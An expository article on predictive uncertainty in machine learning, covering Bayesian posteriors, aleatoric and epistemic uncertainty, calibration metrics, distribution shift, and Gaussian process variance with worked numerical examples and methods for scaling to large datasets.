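# Predictive uncertainty in neural networks and Gaussian processes

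## Predictive uncertainty and how it is measured

Predictive uncertainty is the doubt about a model's prediction for a particular input. A weather model can express it as a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain, and a house valuation model can express it as a range, such as 300,000 plus or minus 20,000. Some statistical methods produce such figures automatically. A Gaussian process, for example, learns a function and returns a variance with every predicted value. Neural networks produce similar-looking figures, but these are often less reliable.

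Neural networks and Gaussian processes are both methods of supervised learning. The learner receives a training set of inputs x with their recorded outputs y, for example tissue images with a pathologist's diagnosis of each, and has to predict y for new inputs. A neural network predicts through a long chain of simple calculations that depend on adjustable numbers called weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the recorded ones, and training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Training ends with a single setting of the weights, called a point estimate, which the network uses for every later prediction.

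A prediction can be a single value or a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome. *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) illustrates the difference with a car approaching a fork in the road. From the middle lane, about half of the recorded drivers steer left and half right. If a network must return one steering angle and its loss is squared error, it does best by returning the average, which points the car at the divider. A predictive distribution would have two peaks, one for each direction, with almost no probability between them.

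A classification network outputs a probability distribution over the classes. It computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. But these probabilities come from a single setting of the network's weights. Other settings might have fitted the training data equally well and given different answers, and the output doesn't reflect that.

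### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics takes the other settings into account. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of three types of coin, which land heads with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Someone draws a coin and tosses it three times, and it lands heads each time. The prior is the probability of each type before any toss, which is 1/3. The likelihood is the probability of three heads under each type, which is 0.008, 0.125 and 0.512 respectively. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the results add up to 1 gives posterior probabilities of 0.012, 0.194 and 0.794.

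The posterior predictive is the average of the three types' predictions, weighted by the posterior:

0.012 × 0.2 + 0.194 × 0.5 + 0.794 × 0.8 ≈ 0.73

Keeping only the best-fitting type would have given 0.80, and a fit that allowed any probability would have given 1.00 from only three tosses.

For a network with weights w and training data D, the same average runs over all weight settings:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

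Here p(w | D) is the posterior and p(y | x, w) is the prediction under one setting of w. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that this posterior can be computed exactly only for the simplest networks, and many of the methods they review approximate it.

Many straight lines fit five noisy data points acceptably well. These lines nearly agree among the points but spread apart beyond them. The posterior predictive distribution averages over the lines' predictions, so it gets wider the further a new input lies from the points.

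### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

In the coin example, if 30 tosses have now produced 24 heads, the type with probability 0.8 holds more than 99% of the posterior. The data have removed almost all doubt about which type of coin it is. That doubt was epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which function is right. The next toss still has about a 20% chance of coming up tails. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and does not shrink with more tosses.

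Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can produce similar numbers. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) quotes the case of a weather forecaster who may be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from little data. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares several doctors who all find a case too unclear to diagnose with several doctors who give contradictory diagnoses. Averaging the doctors' opinions can produce the same even spread over diseases in both cases. The difference may not matter to someone who must act at once, but it matters to anyone who can wait, collect more data or ask for help.

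The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than these examples suggest. Henning points out that the uncertainty in a coin flip is aleatoric only while nobody measures the throw. The coin's speed and spin determine how it lands, so once they are known, the remaining uncertainty is about the mechanics, which can be learned. Heiss and colleagues describe a model that uses only a house's price and floor area to predict whether it will sell within a month. Among houses with the same price and floor area, some sell in that time and others don't, and the model has to treat this variation as noise. Adding the location explains much of it. The choice of model also matters. A straight line fitted to a curved trend leaves scatter that more data won't reduce, but a more flexible model could learn the curve. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore call the division a modelling convention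 that depends on the model class and the features.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and would give up both terms, because researchers have used them for too many quantities. "Aleatoric" has meant the uncertainty a model would retain after unlimited data, the randomness in the process that generated the training data, the randomness in the test data, and an estimate computed from a model trained on a finite sample. These quantities coincide only in special cases. The paper argues that a definite split into reducible and irreducible parts requires choosing a loss function for the decision at hand, a method of learning, and a policy for collecting new data.

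The last of these matters most for inputs unlike the training data, as Young (2026) proves with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. There are two possible inputs, 0 and 1. All training data sit at input 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. The label at input 1 equals a hidden bit that does not affect the labels at input 0. A million more examples at input 0 would not change the uncertainty about the label at input 1, but a single example at input 1 would remove it. The standard measure counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic, but the standard definition excludes it, because it defines epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more training data removes. Even if one training example in a thousand falls at input 1, it takes on the order of a thousand examples to reduce the uncertainty appreciably.

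Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data could reduce, where "more data" has to mean some data, possibly from a source that nobody has yet sampled. Under this definition, and with the model and its inputs fixed, the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is still useful in practice, and most of the literature continues to use both terms.

### Calibration

Probabilities are easier to check over many predictions than against a single outcome, since a 70% chance of rain is compatible with a dry day. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right: of all the tumours to which it gives a 40% chance of being malignant, 40% should be malignant. For problems with many classes, researchers usually require only that the class with the highest probability be correct as often as that probability implies. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern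 Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) also uses this weaker condition.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) used it as its main measure of calibration, taking it from Naeini et al. (2015). To calculate ECE, predictions are sorted by confidence into bins of equal width. The gap between average confidence and accuracy is found for each bin, and the gaps are averaged, weighted by each bin's share of the predictions. Suppose there are ten predictions in two bins. Four have confidences of 0.35, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.45, and two of them are right. The other six have confidences of 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95, and four of them are right. The gaps are 0.10 and about 0.23, and weighting them by 0.4 and 0.6 gives an ECE of about 0.18.

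| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The ECE is 0.18. With a single bin it would have been 0.10, because the model is underconfident on the first four and overconfident on the other six, and the errors partly cancel. This dependence on the bins is a known weakness of the measure. Calibration itself is also limited, because it is a property of a whole set of predictions. Heiss and colleagues observe that a network can be calibrated on average over a dataset while its confidence is too high for some kinds of input and too low for others.

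A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give its user almost no information. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. One forecaster gives a 30% chance every day. Another gives 90% on 20 of the days, of which 18 turn out wet, and 15% on the remaining 80, of which 12 turn out wet. Both have an ECE of zero. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) measures the difference by assigning a loss of 1 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day and a loss of 3 to being caught without one in the rain. Carrying an umbrella then has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%. Someone who follows the constant forecast carries one every day, for a total loss of 70. Someone who follows the varying forecast loses 2 from carrying an umbrella on dry days and 36 from being caught without one, for a total of 38. The constant forecast lacks what is usually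 called sharpness.

On a finite sample, ECE can be lower for an uninformative model than for one that reports the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which events have different true probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports each probability exactly never repeats a forecast, so without binning each forecast is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1, and the ECE is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Binning reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because replacing all forecasts with their average never raises the binned ECE either. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence of a good model.

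### Scores for single predictions

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures calibration and sharpness together. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over all test inputs. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 for the correct answer gives 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Lower scores are better, and the constant rain forecast scores 0.61 while the varying one scores 0.40. NLL is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster cannot improve the expected score by reporting anything other than the true probabilities. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) write in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that NLL can put too much weight on very small probabilities, so that a few confident mistakes dominate the average. The Brier score, another proper scoring rule, uses the squared difference between the predicted probabilities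 and the outcome, so its penalty for a confident mistake is bounded.

ECE, NLL and the Brier score all require the correct answers. Predictive entropy does not, so it is available at the moment of prediction. It measures how evenly a predictive distribution spreads over the classes:

H = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x)

The sum runs over the classes. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, 0.69 for an even split between two classes, and 2.30 for an even split among ten. As the example of the doctors shows, entropy cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, although comparing several networks' predictions makes it possible to split it into two parts. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that using entropy to choose which examples to label next directs effort to inputs that will stay noisy.

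Entropy, or any other uncertainty score, can also be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Detection is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged, as the threshold for flagging an input falls. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. If three familiar inputs have entropies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.5 and 1.2, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every entropy would not change it, and a high AUROC is not evidence of calibration.

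### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the data a model was trained on and that of the data it is used on. It can occur without any unusual inputs. For example, the mix of patients at a clinic may change even though the training data included every type of patient. An input is out of distribution (OOD) when the process that generated the training data would rarely or never produce it.

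The mildest departures are corruptions, which degrade an input but leave its subject recognisable. CIFAR-10-C, a common test set, applies 19 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and compression artefacts, to small photographs at five levels of severity each. *TASTE* (2026) describes these changes as largely preserving what the image shows. The correct label is still one of the classes the model learned, so ECE and NLL remain usable. According to Ovadia and colleagues, a good model should stay calibrated, becoming correspondingly more uncertain as the corruption worsens and its accuracy falls.

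Inputs from a new setting also keep their familiar labels, but they differ from the training data in naturally occurring ways that nobody has listed in advance. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with such shifts. In one, a model learns to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from another. In a second, it learns to name animals photographed by one set of automatic cameras and is tested on pictures from cameras in other places. Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to artificial corruptions may not carry over to these shifts, so a good result on CIFAR-10-C is limited evidence of how a model will perform in a new hospital.

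When an input belongs to a class never seen in training, every label the model can choose is wrong. Researchers call this semantic shift, in contrast to covariate shift, where the known labels still apply. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) argues that the model should make no prediction under semantic shift. Because there is no correct label, researchers cannot compare confidence with accuracy, so they use entropy and AUROC instead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) objects that these scores measure uncertainty about which known label fits, rather than uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution. For example, a classifier for cats and dogs may be rightly unsure about a blurred photograph of a cat, but may label an aeroplane "dog" with high confidence if the aeroplane shares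 the features the network uses to tell dogs from cats.

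## How a Gaussian process computes a variance with each prediction

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. With a GP, the posterior predictive distribution can average over curves as well as the straight lines of the previous section. For regression (predicting a number) with Gaussian noise, this average has an exact formula.

*Regression* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), a chapter of the standard textbook on the subject, defines a Gaussian process (GP) as a collection of random variables in which every finite subset is jointly Gaussian. Each input x has one variable, the function's value f(x). A joint Gaussian distribution has a mean for each variable and a covariance for each pair, which measures how strongly the two vary together. A GP therefore needs a mean function, which most users set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between f(x)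 and f(x′). The prior variance k(x, x) is the variance of f(x) before any data arrive.

A function has infinitely many values, but a prediction uses only those at the training inputs and the new input. The definition of a Gaussian process guarantees that leaving out the rest does not change the prediction.

The most common kernel is the squared-exponential kernel, also known as the Gaussian or RBF kernel:

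k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The signal variance s² sets how far the function typically deviates from its mean, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly it changes. With both equal to 1, the covariance between the function's values at two inputs is 0.88 when the inputs are 0.5 apart, 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at 2, and practically zero at 5. Other kernels describe other kinds of function. For example, if a straight line's intercept and slope have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1, the line is a GP with kernel 1 + xx′. *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (Lin, 2025) also describes a periodic kernel for functions that repeat, and notes that adding or multiplying two valid kernels gives another.

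### Conditioning on the data

Suppose there are n observations y, each equal to the value of a function f at a training input plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between the training inputs. The observations then have covariance K + σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, so the noise adds σ² to each diagonal entry. Let k\* be the vector of kernel values between a new input x\* and each training input, which are the covariances between f(x\*) and the observations.

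Under the prior, f(x\*) and y are jointly Gaussian. To find the distribution of f(x\*) once y is known, split it into a weighted sum of the observations and a remainder r:

f(x\*) = k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y + r

These weights make the remainder uncorrelated with the observations, because

Cov(r, y) = k\*ᵀ − k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(K + σ²I) = 0

For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance implies independence. Learning y fixes the weighted sum and reveals nothing about r, which still has mean zero and the same variance as before. The posterior for f(x\*) is therefore Gaussian, with

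mean = k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k\*

The first term of the variance is the prior variance at x\*. The second is the amount the observations remove. It contains k\* twice, so an observation that hardly covaries with f(x\*) removes almost nothing. The inverse matrix reduces the amount removed when observations are noisy or provide overlapping information. Computing this inverse is the slowest step when there are many observations.

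### An example with two observations

Suppose the training inputs are 0 and 1 with targets 0 and 1, the kernel is squared-exponential with length scale 1 and signal variance 1, and the noise variance is 0.01. The kernel value between the two inputs is exp(−0.5) = 0.6065, so K + σ²I has 1.01 on the diagonal and 0.6065 off it. Its determinant is 1.01² − 0.6065² = 0.6522. The inverse therefore has 1.01/0.6522 = 1.5486 on the diagonal and −0.6065/0.6522 = −0.9299 off it.

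At x\* = 0.5, both training inputs are 0.5 away, and both entries of k\* are exp(−0.125) = 0.8825. Multiplying the inverse by the targets (0, 1) gives (−0.9299, 1.5486), so the mean is

0.8825 × (−0.9299) + 0.8825 × 1.5486 = 0.546

For the variance, multiplying the inverse by k\* gives 0.8825 × (1.5486 − 0.9299) = 0.5459 in both places. The observations remove

0.8825 × 0.5459 + 0.8825 × 0.5459 = 0.9635

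from the prior variance of 1, which leaves 0.036. The square root of this, the standard deviation, is 0.19, so the model gives f(0.5) a 95% chance of lying within about 0.37 of 0.55. A new noisy measurement at 0.5 would have variance 0.046, because its own noise adds 0.01. In the terms of the previous section, 0.036 is epistemic and 0.01 is aleatoric.

Either observation alone would remove 0.8825² / 1.01 = 0.77 from the prior variance. Adding the two amounts would give 1.54, which is more than the prior variance. Because the two function values covary, the second observation partly repeats the information in the first, and the negative entries of the inverse correct for this.

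At x\* = 2, the entries of k\* are exp(−2) = 0.1353 and exp(−0.5) = 0.6065. The inverse times k\* is now (−0.3545, 0.8134), and the observations remove

0.1353 × (−0.3545) + 0.6065 × 0.8134 = 0.4454

which leaves a variance of 0.55. At x\* = 5, the larger entry of k\* is 0.0003, and the observations remove less than a millionth.

| New input | Covariance with f(0) | Covariance with f(1) | Mean | Variance removed | Variance left |
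|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0.6065 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.8825 | 0.8825 | 0.55 | 0.964 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.1353 | 0.6065 | 0.81 | 0.445 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 1.00 |

With the kernel and noise level fixed, the variance depends only on where the inputs lie, because the targets appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. If the second target were 100 instead of 1, the mean at 0.5 would rise to about 55 but the variance would still be 0.036, even though a jump of 100 is extremely improbable under a prior with a standard deviation of 1.

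The other main property, shown in the last row of the table, is that the mean and variance return to their prior values far from the data. For the squared-exponential kernel, Broderick (2026), in *Gaussian Processes for Regression*, counts as far anything more than a handful of length scales away. This return requires a kernel whose covariance fades with distance. The covariance of the straight-line kernel 1 + xx′ does not fade, and the variance keeps growing as the input moves away from the data. A later section examines whether this behaviour makes the variance a reliable signal of unfamiliar inputs.

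### How much depends on the kernel

The formula always returns a variance, and in that sense the uncertainty is built in. But the number depends heavily on a kernel that somebody had to choose. In the example, halving the length scale to 0.5 reduces the covariance between f(0.5) and each training value from 0.88 to 0.61, and the covariance between the two training values from 0.61 to 0.14. The same calculation now gives a variance at 0.5 of

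1 − 2 × 0.6065² / (1.01 + 0.1353) = 0.36

This is ten times the earlier figure, from the same two observations. The mean hardly moves, from 0.55 to 0.53.

*Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026) shows that the expected squared error under a wrong kernel equals the variance the right kernel would have given, plus an excess from weighting the observations wrongly. Suppose the true length scale is 0.5 and the user assumes 1. At input 0.5, the right kernel's variance is 0.358 and the excess is 0.0006. The predictions are almost as accurate as they could be, so checking their accuracy alone would give the user little reason to suspect the kernel. But the stated variance is 0.036, so an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contains it about 47% of the time.

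The variance depends on the kernel's shape as well as its length scale. The squared-exponential kernel produces analytic functions, which are so smooth that their values on any small interval determine them everywhere. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, argue that the function being modelled is rarely this smooth, and that assuming it is makes the variance unrealistically small. They computed the variance over a square with both inputs running from −2 to 2, using noise-free observations on a grid in the corner where both inputs were between 1 and 2. With a length scale of 2, the variance was essentially zero over the neighbouring region between 0 and 1, which contained no data.

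They also prove a bound for one-dimensional inputs. With a signal variance of 1 and n noise-free observations anywhere in an interval of width w, the variance throughout the interval is at most

2 (√2 w / ℓ)²ⁿ / n!

For an interval two length scales wide, 30 observations bring the bound below 0.00001, even if all 30 lie in the first tenth of the interval. This is compatible with the two-point example, where the variance returned to its prior value as the new input moved away from a fixed number of observations, because here the observations accumulate within a fixed region. Noise slows the decline but does not prevent it, provided the observations eventually fill some small region densely. Estimating the length scale from the data doesn't help either, since a shorter length scale slows the decline equally across the whole region.

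Kernels from the Matérn family assume less smoothness. One common member, with r for the distance between two inputs and a signal variance of 1, is

k(r) = (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ)

Functions drawn from a GP with this Matérn kernel have a slope everywhere, but the slope can change abruptly. In the two-point example with length scale 1, the kernel gives a variance of 0.17 at input 0.5, about five times the squared-exponential figure. Karvonen and Oates prove that under a Matérn kernel the variance at a point cannot shrink to zero unless observations come arbitrarily close to that point. They recommend this kernel, or the next smoother one in the family, as the default when there is no real prior information. They argue against the squared-exponential kernel as a default but accept that it often works. The packages GPy and scikit-learn default to the squared-exponential kernel.

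### Setting the kernel from the data

In practice, users usually choose a family of kernels and let the data set its parameters. The usual criterion is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density that the model gives to the observed targets after averaging over all functions in the prior:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + σ²I) − (n/2) log 2π

Lin calls the first part the data-fit term and the second the model-complexity term. The data-fit term penalises parameters that make the observed targets surprising, while the model-complexity term penalises models that spread their probability over many different datasets, as a GP with a very short length scale does. An optimiser adjusts the length scale, signal variance and noise variance together to maximise the sum of the two terms.

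Choosing the length scale and noise level by marginal likelihood can work well with enough data. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a GP with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fitted the data with three length scales. With the length scale fixed at 0.3, the fitted noise fell to 0.00005, because the function was flexible enough to pass through nearly every point, and the error bars grew rapidly between points. With it fixed at 3, the fitted noise rose to 0.89 and the model treated most of the variation as noise. The same scatter can therefore be fitted as a fast-changing function or as noise, depending on the kernel. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true values than for either of these fits.

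Two observations provide much less information about the length scale. In the example above, the marginal likelihood is highest at a length scale of about 0.47, but it is only about 5% lower at 1. The data therefore barely distinguish the two length scales, although the predictive variances they give at input 0.5 differ by a factor of more than ten. The predictive formula treats the chosen length scale as known, so the reported variance omits uncertainty about it. Fitting the kernel also makes the variance depend indirectly on the targets, because the targets influence which length scale the optimiser selects.

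Maximising the marginal likelihood can give a length scale that makes the predictions absurdly certain. Suppose two noise-free targets are both 1, the prior mean is 0 and the signal variance is 1. The kernel value c between the two inputs approaches 1 as the length scale grows. The data-fit term contains yᵀK⁻¹y = 2/(1 + c), which falls towards 1. The determinant of K is 1 − c², which falls towards zero, so its logarithm goes to minus infinity and the marginal likelihood rises without limit. The best length scale is therefore infinite, so every function in the model is flat and the predictive variance is zero everywhere, even though there are only two measurements.

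Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, prove that this happens for Matérn-type kernels whenever two or more noise-free observations all differ from the prior mean by the same constant. Such data can arise when two computer models of the same phenomenon differ by a constant offset, or when a search for the best setting of a machine begins in a region where its performance is flat. Fitting the signal variance at the same time does not prevent the failure, and neither does choosing the length scale by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from the others. Assuming some noise helps, but the fitted function then no longer passes exactly through the data, and in their numerical tests a large enough assumed noise level still gave an infinite length scale. A prior on the length scale keeps it finite, but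 the result then depends on that prior.

A Gaussian process can remain overconfident even with more data. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) cites a 2021 result by Hadji and Szabó on squared-exponential kernels with a length scale set by marginal likelihood. The result concerns the model's credible region, a set of functions to which the posterior gives a stated probability, such as 95%. For a large class of true functions, the probability that this region contains the truth goes to zero as data accumulate.

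Because of these results, the variance needs to be checked separately. Graziani and Ngom (2025), in *Kernel Model Validation*, argue that GP uncertainty estimates have quite limited value without a statement of how well calibrated they are. A GP predicts a joint Gaussian distribution over several outputs, so they test whether held-out measurements look like a draw from that distribution, including the correlations between errors at nearby inputs. If the kernel is adequate, they should. Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock (2026), in *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors*, change the posterior instead. They fit it mainly to produce a good predictive distribution, without assuming that the model is correct. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, this posterior was better calibrated than standard GPs when the model was wrong.

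### Classification

The exact formula requires each observation to equal the function's value, with or without added Gaussian noise (Garnett, "Gaussian Processes," in *Bayesian Optimization*, 2023). Class labels don't meet this requirement, because a label of 0 or 1 is not the value of a smooth function plus a small Gaussian error.

A GP classifier for two classes places the GP prior on a hidden function f, whose value is used as a logit. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) turns this value into the probability of class 1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior over the hidden values is proportional to the Gaussian prior multiplied by one logistic factor for each label. That product is not Gaussian, and the integrals needed for a prediction have no closed form.

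The simplest replacement is the Laplace approximation. It uses an optimiser to find the most probable hidden values at the training inputs, then replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on those values. The curvature of the log posterior at that point determines the Gaussian's width. The resulting variance has the same form as in regression, except that the noise variance for each training point becomes 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the fitted probability of class 1 at that point. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, each label provides no more information than a measurement with a noise variance of 4.

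In the two-point example, let the targets 0 and 1 now be class labels, with the same kernel of length scale 1. The most probable hidden values are −0.18 and 0.18, so the fitted probabilities are 0.46 and 0.54, and the effective noise variance is 4.03. The variance of the hidden function at input 0.5 is

1 − 2 × 0.8825² / (1 + 4.03 + 0.6065) = 0.72

With measured values it was 0.036. The variance also now depends on the labels, because they determine the fitted probabilities.

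The classifier computes a class probability by averaging the logistic function over the Gaussian for the hidden value. Uncertainty about the hidden value moves this probability towards 0.5. For example, the probability is 0.88 if the hidden value is known to be 2, but about 0.77 if the hidden value has mean 2 and variance 4. Far from the data, the probability returns to 0.5 if the kernel is squared-exponential and the prior mean is zero.

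Other methods choose the Gaussian differently. Expectation propagation adjusts it one label at a time to match means and variances, and variational inference searches for the Gaussian that minimises a measure of divergence from the true posterior. All of them add approximation error to any error in the kernel. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) avoided approximation error in their experiments for *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* by treating a dataset of two clusters as a regression problem with Gaussian noise, for which the GP posterior can be computed exactly.

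## What Gaussian process variance costs as data grow

The GP formulas for the mean and variance both contain the inverse of K + σ²I, a matrix with one row and one column for every observation. Storing this matrix for n observations takes memory proportional to n². A million observations give 10¹² entries, which fill 8 terabytes in double precision (8 bytes each).

Software usually uses Cholesky factorisation instead of computing the inverse. It finds a lower-triangular matrix L for which LLᵀ = K + σ²I, then solves the remaining equations by substitution. L has about n²/2 entries, and each requires a sum of up to n products, so the total is about n³/3 arithmetic operations. Doubling the data multiplies the time by eight. At 10¹³ operations a second, a million observations would take about nine hours. Fitting the kernel by marginal likelihood repeats the factorisation for every parameter setting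 that the optimiser tries.

After the factorisation, a variance still takes more computation than a mean. The mean is k\*ᵀ times the vector (K + σ²I)⁻¹y, which is the same for every new input. Software can therefore store this vector, and each prediction then takes about n multiplications. The variance has k\* on both sides of the inverse, so each new input requires solving a new linear system, which takes about n² operations. With a million observations, the variance takes about a million times as many operations as the mean.

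Wang, Pleiss and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Gaussian Processes on a Million Data Points*, put the limit of standard methods at about ten thousand observations. Most methods for larger datasets replace the model with one that needs less computation, which changes the variance.

### Inducing points

An inducing-point method summarises the data through the function's values at m chosen inputs, called inducing points, with m much smaller than n. It replaces K with AB⁻¹Aᵀ, where A holds the kernel values between the training inputs and the inducing points, and B holds those among the inducing points. This reduces the time from n³ to nm², a factor of a million for a million observations and a thousand inducing points.

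If a\* holds the kernel values between a new input and the inducing inputs, the variance becomes

k(x\*, x\*) − a\*ᵀB⁻¹a\* + a\*ᵀ(B + AᵀA/σ²)⁻¹a\*

The second term subtracts the variance that knowing the inducing values exactly would remove. The third adds back the variance due to the remaining uncertainty about those values.

The resulting variance can be too small in one place and too large in another. In the earlier example, with observations at 0 and 1, a length scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, a single inducing point at 0.5 gives a variance of 0.006 at 0.5, compared with the exact value of 0.036. The method treats each observation as a measurement of 0.88 × f(0.5) plus noise, and ignores the part of f(0) and f(1) that f(0.5) does not determine. At input 2 the variance is 0.90 instead of 0.55, because f(0.5) alone carries little information about f(2). Inducing points at 0 and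 1 would give the exact variance.

Lin describes how Titsias, in 2009, chose inducing points systematically by maximising a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. The bound contains a penalty equal to the variance that the inducing values leave unexplained at the training inputs, divided by 2σ², where σ² is the noise variance. In the example, the penalty is 0.44/0.02 = 22. Raising the noise variance to 1 would reduce it to 0.22. The penalty therefore pushes an optimiser that also sets the noise variance towards overestimating it. When this happens, epistemic uncertainty appears in the output as aleatoric uncertainty.

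In 2013 Hensman and colleagues rewrote the bound as a sum over observations, so training can use small random batches and the computation per step no longer depends on n. Wenger, Wu and colleagues show both faults in this version in *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024). In their one-dimensional example, it attributed almost all deviation from the mean to noise and gave almost no variance at an inducing point in a region with few data. They expect such inducing points to be more common when inputs have many dimensions.

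The number of inducing points needed depends on how the data are spread. In a test with 10,000 observations, Lin found that 20 inducing points were enough when the inputs clustered around zero, but 1,024 were too few when they covered a long regular grid.

### Grids and nearest neighbours

For some datasets, the exact variance takes much less time and memory to compute. Suppose p weather stations each record a temperature on the same q days, and the kernel is a product of one kernel for place and one for time. The full matrix then factorises into a p × p matrix and a q × q matrix, and computing time grows as p³ + q³ instead of p³q³. For 5,000 stations and 1,000 days, the two smaller matrices hold 26 million numbers, compared with 25 trillion in the full matrix.

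A single missing reading breaks this factorisation. Lin's remedy treats the matrix for the available readings as part of the matrix for the complete grid. Multiplying it by a vector is therefore still fast, and an iterative solver needs only these products. Lin tested this on Nordic temperature records with up to five million grid values. With 10% of the values withheld for testing, the exact model reached an NLL of −1.14 on them (NLL can be negative when outcomes are continuous). The best of three approximate methods reached −0.57, so the exact model gave the true temperatures a probability density about 1.8 times as high on average. The exact model took 29 minutes, and the approximate methods took between 150 and 500. The method requires data on at least a partial grid, and its product kernel assumes that two readings are closely related only if they are close in both place and time.

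Wilson and Nickisch proposed in 2015 to place the inducing points on a grid and interpolate between them, so that the data themselves need not lie on a grid. This works when the inputs have few dimensions, but the grid grows exponentially with each added dimension. Thirty grid points per dimension make 900 in two dimensions and more than 600 billion in eight.

Nearest-neighbour methods use only the observations closest to each point. The Vecchia approximation, for example, puts the observations in order and models each one as depending on a few earlier neighbours, often about 30. With a fixed kernel, dropping observations can't reduce a prediction's variance. In the two-point example, using only the nearest observation raises the variance from 0.55 to 0.64 at input 2 and from 0.036 to 0.23 at input 0.5. The increase is usually much smaller when a point has dozens of close neighbours, but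 these methods can miss patterns that extend over long distances.

### Iterative solvers

Iterative solvers keep the original model and look for a cheaper solution to its equations. The vector v = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y is also the one that minimises

½ vᵀ(K + σ²I)v − vᵀy

The method of conjugate gradients starts from a guess and improves it step by step. Each step multiplies the matrix by a vector, which takes about n² operations, and far fewer than n steps are often enough. Wang and colleagues computed a few rows of the matrix at a time and discarded them after use, so memory use grew only in proportion to n.

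"Exact Gaussian Processes on a Million Data Points" reports training exact GPs on more than a million observations. It estimates that training on a dataset of that size generally takes a few days on eight GPUs, but with better starting values for the kernel parameters, training took under two hours. On standard regression datasets, the exact GP often had less than half the error of inducing-point methods. After training, a stored approximation to the inverse kernel matrix provided both means and variances in under a second.

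Lin estimates the variance from random samples of the posterior. Each sample starts as a random function from the prior, and a correction computed from the data turns it into a posterior sample. The correction requires solving the linear equations once for each sample, and the solution can be reused for any number of new inputs. Lin typically used 64 samples and took the variance of their values at each input. A variance estimated from 64 Gaussian samples has a standard error of about 18%, which is small compared with the errors that a wrong length scale can cause.

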